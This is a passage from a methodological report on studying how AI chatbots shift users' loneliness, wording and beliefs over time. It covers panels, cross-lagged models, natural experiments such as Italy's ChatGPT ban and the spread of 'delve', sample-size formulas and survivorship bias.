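A panel also needs a record of the AI system's answers, because they change and often disappear. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that Google's AI-generated search summaries vanish when the user closes the page. Researchers also can't find out how last year's assistant would have answered a question that nobody asked it then.

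Researchers can save what panel members saw by copying pages as they load, as the GESIS extension does. Downloading the same URLs later gives different content, mainly because the researchers' browser isn't logged in, is blocked by paywalls and receives different personalised items.

Researchers can also ask the system a fixed list of questions on a schedule and store the answers. AI Watchman, a project by Metaxa and Engler, does this every week on hundreds of topics. In August 2025 it recorded what may have been a substantial rise in how often GPT-4.1 refused requests about Israel. A month later, GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. The rate was back to normal a week after that, so a monthly check could easily have missed the change.

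An assistant's answers vary at random, so researchers have to ask each question many times. If an assistant refuses 10% of the time, 50 attempts will estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points. The answers also depend on what the assistant has stored about the user, so asking a fixed list of questions shows how the system changed in general but not what any one panel member read. A panel therefore needs to record both the answers to the fixed list and the answers its members read.

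Suppose a company makes its assistant more flattering in June, and a panel's members become more dependent on it between spring and autumn. Without an archive, the researchers might conclude that dependence grows with months of use, when it may have jumped after the update.

### Studies that have linked logs to attitudes

Few published studies follow both logs and attitudes over time. *Beyond the Link* (2025) combines a survey of 2,115 people's ideology and political attitudes with 15 weeks of their web browsing in 2022. Data like these can show whether people on the left and right read different news, but showing whether the news changed anyone's attitudes would require a second survey.

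A study of ChatGPT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), has the same limitation. A pop-up on the ChatGPT website invited heavy users and a comparison group to answer 11 questions, mostly about whether they saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, and the researchers linked the answers to each person's account. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, the study surveyed 4,076 people and used automated classifiers to search over three million conversations for emotional cues. One survey question asked users how their desire to interact with other people had changed with their use of ChatGPT, but the autocomplete experiments showed that people judge such influence poorly.

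The closest study to a panel of AI assistant users is the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, which linked more than 300,000 messages to participants' reports of loneliness and dependence. Heavier users were lonelier at the end, but this finding is observational, like panel evidence, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The trial lasted only four weeks.

Researchers could learn much more from the GESIS panel, which links more than two years of browsing records to surveys. Ramirez and colleagues describe how the panel works but report no findings about attitudes. Some of its browsing data are available to other researchers through the institute's archive.

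### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

The longest-running evidence on assistants comes from panels that use only surveys. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, which were four months apart. At each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and people who increased their use tended to report more isolation four months after that.

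The order of events doesn't settle which caused which. In an invented example, a panel has 1,000 members, 400 of whom are lonely in May. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot, as do 20% of the others. Chatbots have no effect on anyone, so the same changes occur among users and non-users: by September, 80% of the people who were lonely in May still are, and 10% of the others have become lonely. Even so, 54% of chatbot users are lonely in September, compared with 31% of non-users, because people who were already lonely were more likely to use a chatbot.

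| | Used a chatbot in May | Didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely in May | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, lonely in September | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Not lonely in May | 120 | 480 |
| Of these, lonely in September | 12 (10%) | 48 (10%) |
| All who were lonely in September | 172 of 320 (54%) | 208 of 680 (31%) |

Chatbot use in May predicts loneliness in September by a wide margin, because loneliness caused the use and then persisted. This is reverse causation. Comparing people who gave the same answer in May removes the false effect. A cross-lagged model does this for both directions at once:

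loneliness in September = a + b × loneliness in May + c × use in May + error

use in September = d + e × use in May + f × loneliness in May + error

The coefficient c estimates how strongly chatbot use predicts later loneliness among equally lonely people, and f estimates how strongly loneliness predicts later use among people who use chatbots the same amount.

### Why stable differences distort the answer

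The adjustment works in that example because the May answer captures everything about a person that affects both their chatbot use and their later loneliness, which real survey answers don't do. Suppose instead that 400 members are lonely most of the time and report loneliness in 80% of surveys, while the other 600 report it in 20%. In any month, half of the usually lonely people and 20% of the others use a chatbot, regardless of how they feel that month. Chatbots still have no effect on loneliness. The table shows the share who say in September that they are lonely.

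| Answer in May | Used a chatbot in May | Didn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 72% | 58% | 15 points |
| Not lonely | 38% | 26% | 12 points |

A single answer in May doesn't show whether someone is usually lonely or having a bad month. Among people who gave the same answer, the chatbot users include more who are usually lonely, so more of them are lonely again in September, and chatbot use appears to increase loneliness. Similarly, in the other equation, loneliness in May appears to increase later use. A cross-lagged model can therefore find that two things increase each other when neither affects the other.

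The usual remedy is to give each person their own intercept, meaning their usual level over the whole panel, and to study departures from it:

loneliness at time t = average at time t + person's usual difference from it + deviation at time t

Researchers do the same for use and then apply the cross-lagged equations to the deviations. This random-intercept cross-lagged panel model tests whether someone who uses a chatbot more than usual is then lonelier than usual. In the example it would correctly find no effect, because each person's chance of being lonely is the same after months with and without a chatbot. The model needs at least three surveys, because two don't provide enough information to separate a person's usual level from how long a bad spell lasts.

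For studying drift, this remedy has the same weakness as a short test on long-standing users. The model removes any effect that levelled off before the panel began, because it counts that effect as part of the person's usual level. A finding of no effect means only that recent ups and downs in use didn't predict later ups and downs in loneliness. The model would work best for members who started using the assistant during the panel.

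If an influence fades by 10% a week, only about 17% of it is left after four months, so a panel that surveys people every four months could miss an effect that continues as long as people use the system. Researchers who don't know how fast an effect fades should survey at least some members more often.

In their abstract, Folk and Dunn describe increased chatbot use predicting increased loneliness, which is a claim about changes within people. Comparing people with themselves over time would rule out stable differences between them as the explanation. The measure is a weaker point, because the result for isolation rests on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*,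 Dunn argues that people's more stable view of their social lives should be harder to shift. That is plausible, but chance could also produce an effect on one of two measures, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger, since it appeared on both measures.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the rest had left the recruitment website. The surveys measured how heavily people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

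Use was fairly persistent. People whose use was one SD heavier at the start were 0.43 SD heavier users a year later, and they also confided more. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the share who described the relationship in ways that suggested companionship rose from 52% to 66%. This looks like drift towards more personal use, but the group excludes people who had lost interest and stopped, and a language model classified the descriptions.

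The evidence about well-being is weaker. After adjusting for initial well-being, heavier use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later (−0.03 SD, p = 0.51). Zhang and colleagues instead report an indirect path. Heavy users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being at that same survey. Multiplying the two associations gives a further −0.03 SD, which is statistically significant. Heavier users at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person, which was itself associated with lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company.

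The important links in that chain all come from the second survey. The same associations would also appear if people who had lost touch with friends felt worse and turned to chatbots. The first survey didn't ask how much time people spent with others, so the data can't show whether that time fell. With only two surveys, the researchers also couldn't estimate a separate intercept for each person.

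Zhang and colleagues also replaced use at the second survey with simulated use at points between the two surveys, calculated from both measurements. The association between use and well-being stayed negative but weakened as the simulated point moved closer to the first survey. A short-lived effect of chatbots would produce this pattern, but so would people turning to chatbots when they feel bad. The researchers also note that Character.AI may have changed its models during the study, which they could not check. An archive of the chatbots' answers would have helped them look for such changes.

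### When people's circumstances change

Person-level intercepts control only for what stays constant. If someone's relationship ends in June, they may feel lonelier and start talking to a chatbot in the same month, and the chatbot will seem to have caused the loneliness. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves, new relationships and becoming a parent to adjust for them. After a breakup, people tended to have less social connection four months later, but not more social use of chatbots. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain their main result, though the surveys could have missed other events, such as a bereavement or a new boss.

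Traits that change over time are hard to adjust for when they are both a cause and an effect of chatbot use. Someone's isolation in May may result partly from their chatbot use in January, and it may also affect how much they use chatbots in the summer. If researchers hold isolation constant, they remove part of the effect of the January use. If they don't, they attribute to chatbots differences that arise because isolated people choose to use them.

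The inverse-probability weighting that researchers use on recommender logs can avoid this dilemma. Here the probability is each person's chance of using or not using the chatbot, whichever they did, at each survey, given their history up to then. Suppose 100 members have just had a breakup and 80 of them use a chatbot, compared with 180 of the other 900. Each user with a recent breakup counts as 1.25 people, and each non-user with one counts as 5. Weighting everyone else the same way gives 1,000 weighted users and 1,000 weighted non-users, with 100 breakups in each group. Breakups are now equally common among users and non-users, and the researchers haven't had to hold constant anything that the chatbot may have changed. Over several surveys, they multiply each person's weights together.

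The method corrects only for what researchers measure, and rare cases make it unstable here too.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses a related method on social media posts. It matches users of AI companions with people who had a similar estimated probability of becoming users, then compares how the two groups' language changed. Companion users wrote more about other people, expressed more emotion and grief, and showed more signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching helps account for differences visible in people's earlier posts, but it may miss a private crisis that led someone to download a companion app.

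### What a panel can show about cause

A panel can show that people changed, when the change began, how quickly it grew and whether it came before or after heavier use. It can also rule out specific explanations, such as a stable tendency to loneliness or a measured life event. It can't rule out an unmeasured event that changed both a person's use and their outlook, however many surveys it includes. Logs don't solve this problem. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that conversation logs reflect real use much better than laboratory studies do, but they weren't designed to reveal causes.

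Panel results are more convincing when experiments with different weaknesses agree with them, but the experiments on loneliness are mixed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults in which talking to a chatbot left people lonelier, which matches the direction of Folk and Dunn's result. In a study from Dunn's laboratory, students assigned to a supportive chatbot ended up no less lonely than those assigned to keep a journal, and talking to another student helped most. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on social health after three weeks, though their study was small. These experiments were far shorter than Folk and Dunn's panel, so they don't show whether an effect grows over a year.

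Researchers could get closer to an answer by running an experiment inside a panel. They might pay a random 300 of 1,000 members to give up social use of chatbots for two months, then keep surveying everyone for another year. Random assignment would let them estimate the effect of the two-month break. The later surveys would show how long the effect lasted, and the earlier ones would show how unusual the people who agreed to take part were.

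## Natural experiments when almost everyone is exposed

Experiments and panels compare people who use a system with people who use it less or use another version, and this comparison gets weaker as the system spreads. Once nine in ten people use an assistant, those who still avoid it are probably unusual in other ways. They may be older, distrust technology companies or do work it can't help with. Random assignment deals with that problem, but people assigned to go without the assistant still read emails it drafted, work with colleagues who rely on it and pick up its phrases from friends.

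### How spillover misleads a holdout

Spillover is the effect a system has on people through other people's use of it. Suppose that using an assistant moves a person's belief by d. Living among users moves everyone, including non-users, by s × p, where p is the share of people who use the assistant. Users then shift by d + s × p and non-users by s × p. A holdout subtracts one from the other, which leaves only d. Compared with a world without the assistant, the average shift across the whole population is:

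population effect = p × (d + s)

If p is 0.9 and both d and s are 0.10 SD, the holdout estimate is 0.10 SD, but the population has moved by 0.18 SD.

Spillover can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose an assistant's company lowers its users' loneliness by 0.05 SD, but users also call their friends less, which raises everyone's loneliness by 0.09 SD. Users end up 0.04 SD lonelier than if the assistant didn't exist, and non-users 0.09 SD lonelier. Comparing users with a holdout would suggest that the assistant reduces loneliness by 0.05 SD, even though it made both groups lonelier.

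Researchers can capture spillover by comparing populations that have little contact with each other, such as countries, or by following one population through a sudden change in exposure. They can rarely control exposure at this scale, so they look for natural experiments, events that change people's exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

### Bans, outages and launches

An outage cuts everyone off at once and without warning, so researchers can use it to see how people cope without the system. But most outages last hours, which is too short to undo much drift. If influence fades by 10% a week, as in the earlier example, a day without the system removes about 1.5% of it, and a four-week ban removes about a third.

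Staggered launches show what happens when whole populations start using a system. If an assistant reaches Denmark in March and Sweden in September, Sweden can serve as the control group for six months. The company chooses the order, though, and may start where it expects the most enthusiasm. Countries that never get the system are worse controls. In 2024, ChatGPT was unavailable in countries including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which differ from the rest of the world in many other ways.

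Italy offers a better comparison. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned about four weeks later. Researchers usually analyse such events with difference-in-differences, which Microsoft also used for its A/B tests. Here, the control group is other countries. The method assumes that without the ban, Italy would have changed by as much as the control countries did. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can check whether Italy and the control countries had similar trends before the ban. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis for a date when nothing happened and should find no effect.

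Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 software developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, on the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Developers were active on about 23% of days. The ban had no detectable overall effect on this share, with an estimated rise of 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −0.9 to 2.1). Less experienced developers became slightly more active, by about 2 points, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these developers down, though they accept that it might just have been distracting them.

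Placebo tests for a week earlier and for the week before Easter 2022 found no such effects, and dropping any one control country made little difference. The check on earlier trends is weaker because it covers only four days. Many Italians got around the ban. Google searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, and use of the anonymity network Tor both jumped. Other tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, remained available. The estimate therefore probably understates the effect of losing access to AI altogether.

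The result also changed a lot between versions of the paper. The first, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days. Estimates from a few days of data can depend heavily on which people researchers include and how they define output.

For studying drift, a ban has one clear advantage over paying individuals to stop using AI, because their colleagues and friends lose access too. But Italy's ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, so drift had had little time to build up. The end of a ban provides another test, since a change that reverses when access returns probably reflects access itself, while one that persists may be a new habit. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. *The Impact of Generative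 Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) uses the same ban to study a more everyday habit, writing reviews.

When a product launches everywhere on the same day, no country can serve as a control, but researchers can compare activities instead. If people began asking ChatGPT questions they used to ask each other, posts should have fallen most in online communities whose questions a chatbot can answer. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts in these communities rose 5.1% relative to control communities after the launch. The estimate wasn't statistically significant, but its interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. Earlier studies reported falls of 25% on the programming site Stack Overflow and 8.3% in Reddit's advice communities.

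If members of the control communities also started taking questions to ChatGPT, the comparison would leave out the part of the decline that both groups shared. Posts in one group of communities in the study fell steadily from 2019 to late 2025, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have made ChatGPT look responsible for a decline that began three years before its release.

### Synthetic control and the spread of "delve"

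Sometimes no single control group resembles the affected one. The synthetic control method instead uses a weighted average of several unaffected groups, called donors, with weights that make the average follow the affected group's path before the event. The estimated effect is the difference between the affected group and this average after the event.

The method also works for words. In this invented example, the figures are the share of podcast episodes that contain each word.

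| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Donor word A (weight 0.5) | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Donor word B (weight 0.5) | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Synthetic control | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Word that ChatGPT favours | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The favoured word ends up 1.5 points, or a third, above its synthetic control.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used this method to test whether people had started to talk like ChatGPT. They studied speech because ChatGPT may have written the text in which its favoured words appear. To find those words, they had OpenAI's models polish thousands of human texts and recorded which words became more common, with "delve" ranking first. They then transcribed podcasts published between 2017 and April 2026 and kept the 824,634 episodes that a classifier labelled as unscripted conversation.

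Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic control for each favoured word from words whose use had followed a similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The method assumes that the release didn't affect these donor words. To make this more plausible, they left out close synonyms and any word that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts 44% more often than in its synthetic control (interval 22% to 63%). It was about 30% above its control in business and education podcasts, although the education result narrowly missed statistical significance. In sports podcasts it was 7% below its control. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common.

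The researchers ran two kinds of placebo test. In the first, they treated each of the 100 donor words as if ChatGPT favoured it, and none departed from its own control as sharply as "delve" did (p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 placebos). In the second, they assumed different release dates for ChatGPT. The growth of the 36 favoured words hardly changed at 28 earlier dates but sped up by about 8% a year at the real one. The change was largest at a later assumed date, September 2023, which fits a gradual spread but means the test doesn't identify the launch date very precisely.

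These checks make it unlikely that ChatGPT had merely picked up words that were already becoming popular. News events and new technology raised the use of words such as "vaccine" and "GPU", but they are unlikely to explain the rise of words like "boast" and "meticulous", which have no obvious connection to either. A change in who makes podcasts is harder to rule out, since the researchers sampled episodes instead of following the same speakers over time, though the results held when they removed the channels that used the words most.

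Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell below its synthetic control, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a general sample. By then, the press had widely reported the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. Other words ChatGPT favours, including "boast" and "showcase", stayed more common. A researcher who looked only at the final months would have concluded that ChatGPT discourages people from saying "delve".

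The podcast estimates cover all speakers, including people who picked up the words from others without using ChatGPT, so they can't separate direct influence from this spillover. Yakura and colleagues tested direct influence in an experiment with 496 people. A chatbot described pictures using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything about its choice of words. The experiment shows that a conversation with a chatbot can change people's word choice for at least a few minutes, but not whether the change lasts until the next day.

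### A break in trend when the model changes

New versions of a model usually reach all of its users at once, which leaves no control group. Researchers can use a regression kink design to test whether the slope of an outcome's trend changes on the release date. If the outcome falls by 0.001 per week before a release and by 0.004 per week afterwards, the kink is −0.003 per week. This design assumes that everything else affecting the outcome changes smoothly through that date.

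Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, used the design to test whether chatbots make people's ideas more alike. Their concern is a feedback loop, in which a model learns from its users, who then learn from the model. They describe it mathematically as one AI and N − 1 users trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's view a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂. All of them treat the views they receive as independent evidence, although those views partly repeat their own. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer if:

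(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens once both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues caution that the condition may not hold for millions of users, since people give each view less weight as a group grows. Real models also learn from sources other than their users. Still, the equation describes a kind of spillover that holding out individual users cannot remove, because people who never meet can influence each other through a shared model.

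Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They used language models to extract the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis scores the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. For a tree of 1,000 concepts, if the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts typically holds 100 concepts, the score is log 100 / log 1,000, or about 0.67.

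On this measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three model updates the researchers could test. But on four of their six measures, the most recent GPT-3.5 update had no statistically significant effect, and on one of those four the estimated effect was an increase in diversity. Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, although the feedback loop should have lowered both. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, they estimated that updates reduced diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were significant.

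Several other things could bend the trend at an update. A new version may be better at some tasks, so people bring it different questions, or it may attract different users to the site. A major news story in the same week could fill conversations with one topic. Even if the update is the cause, it changes many things about the model at once, and learning from users is only one of them. Running the same test on dates without an update would show how often the trend bends on its own. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity drops at new versions. Their results are a reason to run an experiment, but they are much weaker evidence of drift than the podcast study.

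### Whether new words mean new beliefs

The podcast study is better evidence about habits than about beliefs. A change in wording isn't, by itself, evidence of a change in belief, since someone who says "delve into" instead of "explore" has made no new claim about the world. But people choose words quickly and mostly without deciding to, and the people in the experiment rarely noticed the chatbot's influence. The study shows that a widely used system can change what people do without persuading them of anything. Yakura and colleagues leave open whether ways of thinking spread in the same way.

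Some words do carry a judgement. A person who starts saying "death tax" instead of "inheritance tax" may have turned against the tax, or may only be repeating the phrase they hear most often. Researchers could try to find out which by having a chatbot use one of the two phrases, as in the synonym experiment, and asking people weeks later what they think of the tax.

The diversity scores are also a poor guide to beliefs, because they measure which concepts come up, not what people think about them. Two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate with ChatGPT could raise the same concepts, and they would then count as alike. People could also all come to agree about abortion while their conversations stayed as varied as before.

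National surveys that have asked the same questions for years would allow a more direct test. Researchers could ask each major model the same questions repeatedly and score how strongly it leans towards one answer. They could then use the questions on which the models show no lean to build synthetic controls for the others, as Yakura and colleagues did with words. If public opinion moved towards the models' answers only after people began using the models, and placebo dates showed nothing similar, that would be fairly good evidence of a population-wide shift in belief, including indirect effects on people who have never used a chatbot.

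## Sample size, dropout and survivorship

Researchers running their own experiment have to recruit every participant and keep them for months, whereas a national survey already has thousands of respondents. The earlier formula, 15.7 / d² people per group, gives 1,570 per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. It assumes one survey at the end, and that everyone finishes the study and does what they were assigned to do. In a long study, repeated surveys reduce the number of people needed, while dropout and non-compliance increase it.

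### What repeated surveys add

Much of the variation in people's answers comes from lasting differences between them, which researchers can measure with a survey before exposure. They can then use each person's baseline answer to predict the final one, and compare the groups on the difference between actual and predicted answers. If the baseline and final answers have a correlation of ρ, this multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7 the factor is 0.51, so a study that needed 1,570 people per group would need 801.

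Subtracting the baseline from the final answer works less well, because it multiplies the required sample by 2 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two answers. A study needs 942 people per group if ρ is 0.7, but 1,884 if ρ is 0.4, which is more than it would need if it ignored the baseline.

Extra surveys also help. If all the surveys correlate equally with each other, one baseline and the average of m later surveys multiply the sample by:

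(1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m − ρ²

| Surveys, each pair correlated at 0.7 | People per group for 0.1 SD |
|---|---|
| One final | 1,570 |
| One baseline, one final | 801 |
| Two baselines, one final | 665 |
| One baseline, two final | 565 |
| One baseline, four final | 447 |

Each extra follow-up survey reduces the required sample by less than the one before, because averaging removes only the fluctuations in a person's answers. Even with unlimited follow-up surveys, the design would need about 330 people per group. The correlation between baseline and final answers usually falls as the time between them grows. If it is 0.5 after a year, a design with one baseline and one final survey needs about 1,180 people per group.

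The table assumes the effect is the same size at every follow-up, but drift often changes in size over time. Suppose it grows steadily to 0.05 SD after six months and 0.10 SD after twelve. Averaging the two surveys gives an effect of 0.075 SD, and detecting that takes about 1,000 people per group, more than the 801 needed with the twelve-month survey alone. Researchers who expect gradual drift should put the extra surveys before exposure starts or close together at the end, and use any surveys in between to see the shape of the change.

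Repeated surveys can make a trial much more precise, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI assistants. With one final survey of the 500 people who finished, the standard error of the difference between the groups would have been about 0.09 SD. The researchers surveyed people once before the break and four times during it, and their p-value for loneliness implies a standard error of about 0.045. A single survey would have needed roughly four times as many people to match that. But their estimate of 0.10 SD is an average over the two weeks, including a survey only three days in, so it would understate the effect at the end if the effect was still growing.

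### Allowing for dropout and non-compliance

If a share r of participants finish, researchers have to recruit 1/r times as many. Non-compliance costs more, because it shrinks the effect itself. If c is the difference between the groups in actual use of the system, the intention-to-treat effect is c times the full effect, and the sample grows by 1/c². Putting everything together:

n per group = (15.7 / d²) × (1 − ρ²) / (c² × r)

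With an effect of 0.1 SD, a correlation of 0.7, and 0.8 for both c and r, the required sample is 1,564 people per group. Non-compliance and dropout offset almost all of the reduction in sample size from the baseline survey. In the X experiment, about 85% of people kept to their assigned feed, so the gap in use was 70 percentage points, and non-compliance alone doubled the required sample.

To plan for dropout, researchers can look at what happened in similar studies.

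| Study | Length | Started | Finished or analysed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI | 2 weeks | 625 | 500 | 80% |
| Guingrich and Graziano, Replika | 3 weeks | 183 | 155 | 85% |
| Rani and colleagues, judging news | 4 weeks | 105 | 67 | 64% |
| Fang and colleagues, ChatGPT | 4 weeks | 2,539 | 981 | 39% |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 7 weeks | 6,043 | 4,965 | 82% |
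| Folk and Dunn, survey panel | 1 year | 2,149 | 979 | 46% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI | 1 year | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |

Study length only partly explains dropout. The four-week ChatGPT trial, which required a session every day, kept a smaller share of its participants than a year-long panel that required four surveys. In the X experiment, participants only had to leave a setting unchanged and come back once.

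### When a longer study beats a larger one

*Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) points out that investigators have to decide both how long an experiment should run and how many users it should include. For drift, these choices depend on whether the influence lasts. The table shows how many people researchers would have to recruit per group, without a baseline survey, for the earlier example of a system that moves a belief by 0.01 SD a week. It assumes that 2% of the remaining participants leave each week, which would leave 35% after a year, close to the share that remained in the Character.AI panel.

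| Length | If nothing fades | If 10% fades each week |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 3,690 | 6,640 |
| 14 weeks | 1,060 | 3,500 |
| 26 weeks | 390 | 3,030 |
| 52 weeks | 170 | 4,530 |

If influence accumulates, lengthening the study helps far more than adding participants, since doubling the length cuts the required sample by more than half even after dropout. If influence fades, the best length here is around half a year, because after that the effect has nearly stopped growing and the study only loses participants with each extra month.

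*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If effects on beliefs grew at the same speed, a seven-week study would capture about two-thirds of the final effect and need about twice as many people as a study that ran until the effect levelled off. But nobody has shown that effects on beliefs follow the same curve as effects on daily users.

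Typical company tests last between three days and three months, and the participants mostly didn't think that longer tests would reverse the results. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. That is reassuring about engagement, but two months is still short, and it is easier to get the same launch decision than the same effect size.

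The exceptions mostly involve the quality of content. Facebook once removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. A one-month test with more users would have measured the early increase more precisely and still missed the reversal. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long experiment.

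### Why significant results overstate small effects

Small studies tend to overstate the effects they detect, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. Researchers who run online experiments call this the winner's curse.

It may have affected Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.10 SD for loneliness, which was a third of the smallest effect they had planned to detect. Their repeated surveys made the trial more sensitive than planned. With a standard error of 0.045, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.13 SD. But an estimate had to exceed about 0.09 SD to be significant, and theirs only just did. The table shows what would happen if researchers ran the same trial many times.

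| True effect | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 20% | 0.11 SD |
| 0.10 SD | 60% | 0.13 SD |
| 0.30 SD | almost 100% | 0.30 SD |

The published estimate is about what we would expect from a statistically significant result if the true effect were 0.05 SD, but it is also quite compatible with a true effect of 0.10 SD, and the trial can't distinguish the two. A repeat with the same design would need about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, and about 4,000 to have the same chance of detecting 0.05 SD.

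The researchers preregistered separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state and reported both without adjusting for having made two tests, which is common for planned hypotheses. The simplest correction would double the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056. The other social outcomes show effects in the same direction, and some remain significant after an adjustment. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

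Large samples mostly avoid the problem of missing small effects. The four-week French experiment on chatbots and loneliness had 12,365 participants, according to Fortune (2026). With that many people split into two equal groups, researchers could detect an effect of about 0.05 SD from a single final survey.

### When the people who are harmed leave

Survivorship bias arises when researchers measure only the people who kept using a product. Suppose 1,000 users of an assistant all start at 50 on a wellbeing scale. Over a year, 200 of them fall to 30, and 150 of those 200 stop using the assistant. The other 800 stay at 50.

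| | People | Average wellbeing | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 1,000 | 50.0 | |
| Everyone at the end | 1,000 | 46.0 | 4.0 |
| Remaining users at the end | 850 | 48.8 | 1.2 |

The company's records show a loss of about 1.2 points when the true loss is 4. A control group doesn't correct this, because people left only the group that the assistant harmed. Adjusting for baseline wellbeing doesn't help either, because those who left started with the same scores as those who stayed.

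The bias can also hide a loss completely. If the 200 people had started at 40 and fallen to 20, the average for all 1,000 would have fallen from 48 to 44. The remaining users would average 48.2, so wellbeing would seem to have risen slightly from 48. Comparing the remaining users with their own earlier scores would show a loss of 1.2 points, but would still miss the rest of the 4-point loss.

To find the rest, researchers have to measure people who have left, but a random sample is enough. If they interview a random 30 of the 150 and count each as five people, the estimated loss goes back to 4 points. This is much easier when the study has its own contact details for participants and doesn't have to reach them through the product.

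Dropout can also make revenue per user misleading. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) describes a test at the advertising company Perion, which put display ads on a search homepage. After two weeks, net revenue per user was 2.2% higher in the test group. But users liked the new page less and more of them left, and in the long run total revenue fell. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) finds, in a mathematical model, that the average quality of recommendations among users and the rate at which users leave can support opposite conclusions about the same change. For example, a better algorithm might persuade some hard-to-please users to stay, which would lower the average.

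Selecting people by how much they use a product creates a similar bias. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. In a study like this, the month used to identify heavy users affects the apparent trend. If researchers pick people by their use in the last month, they will include those whose use grew and leave out those who quit, so use will appear to rise. If they pick by the first month, they will include some people who were having an unusually busy month, so use will appear to fall.

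### Putting bounds on dropout

Dropping out of a study, like leaving a product, can bias results if it depends on the treatment. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 263 of the 306 people assigned to two weeks without AI finished (85.9%), compared with 237 of the 319 assigned to one day (74.3%). The two-week group's much larger bonus probably explains much of the gap.

Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much a gap like this could matter. They assume that everyone who would have finished in the control group would also have finished in the two-week group. The two-week group's finishers then include some extra people who would have dropped out of the control group. Their share is:

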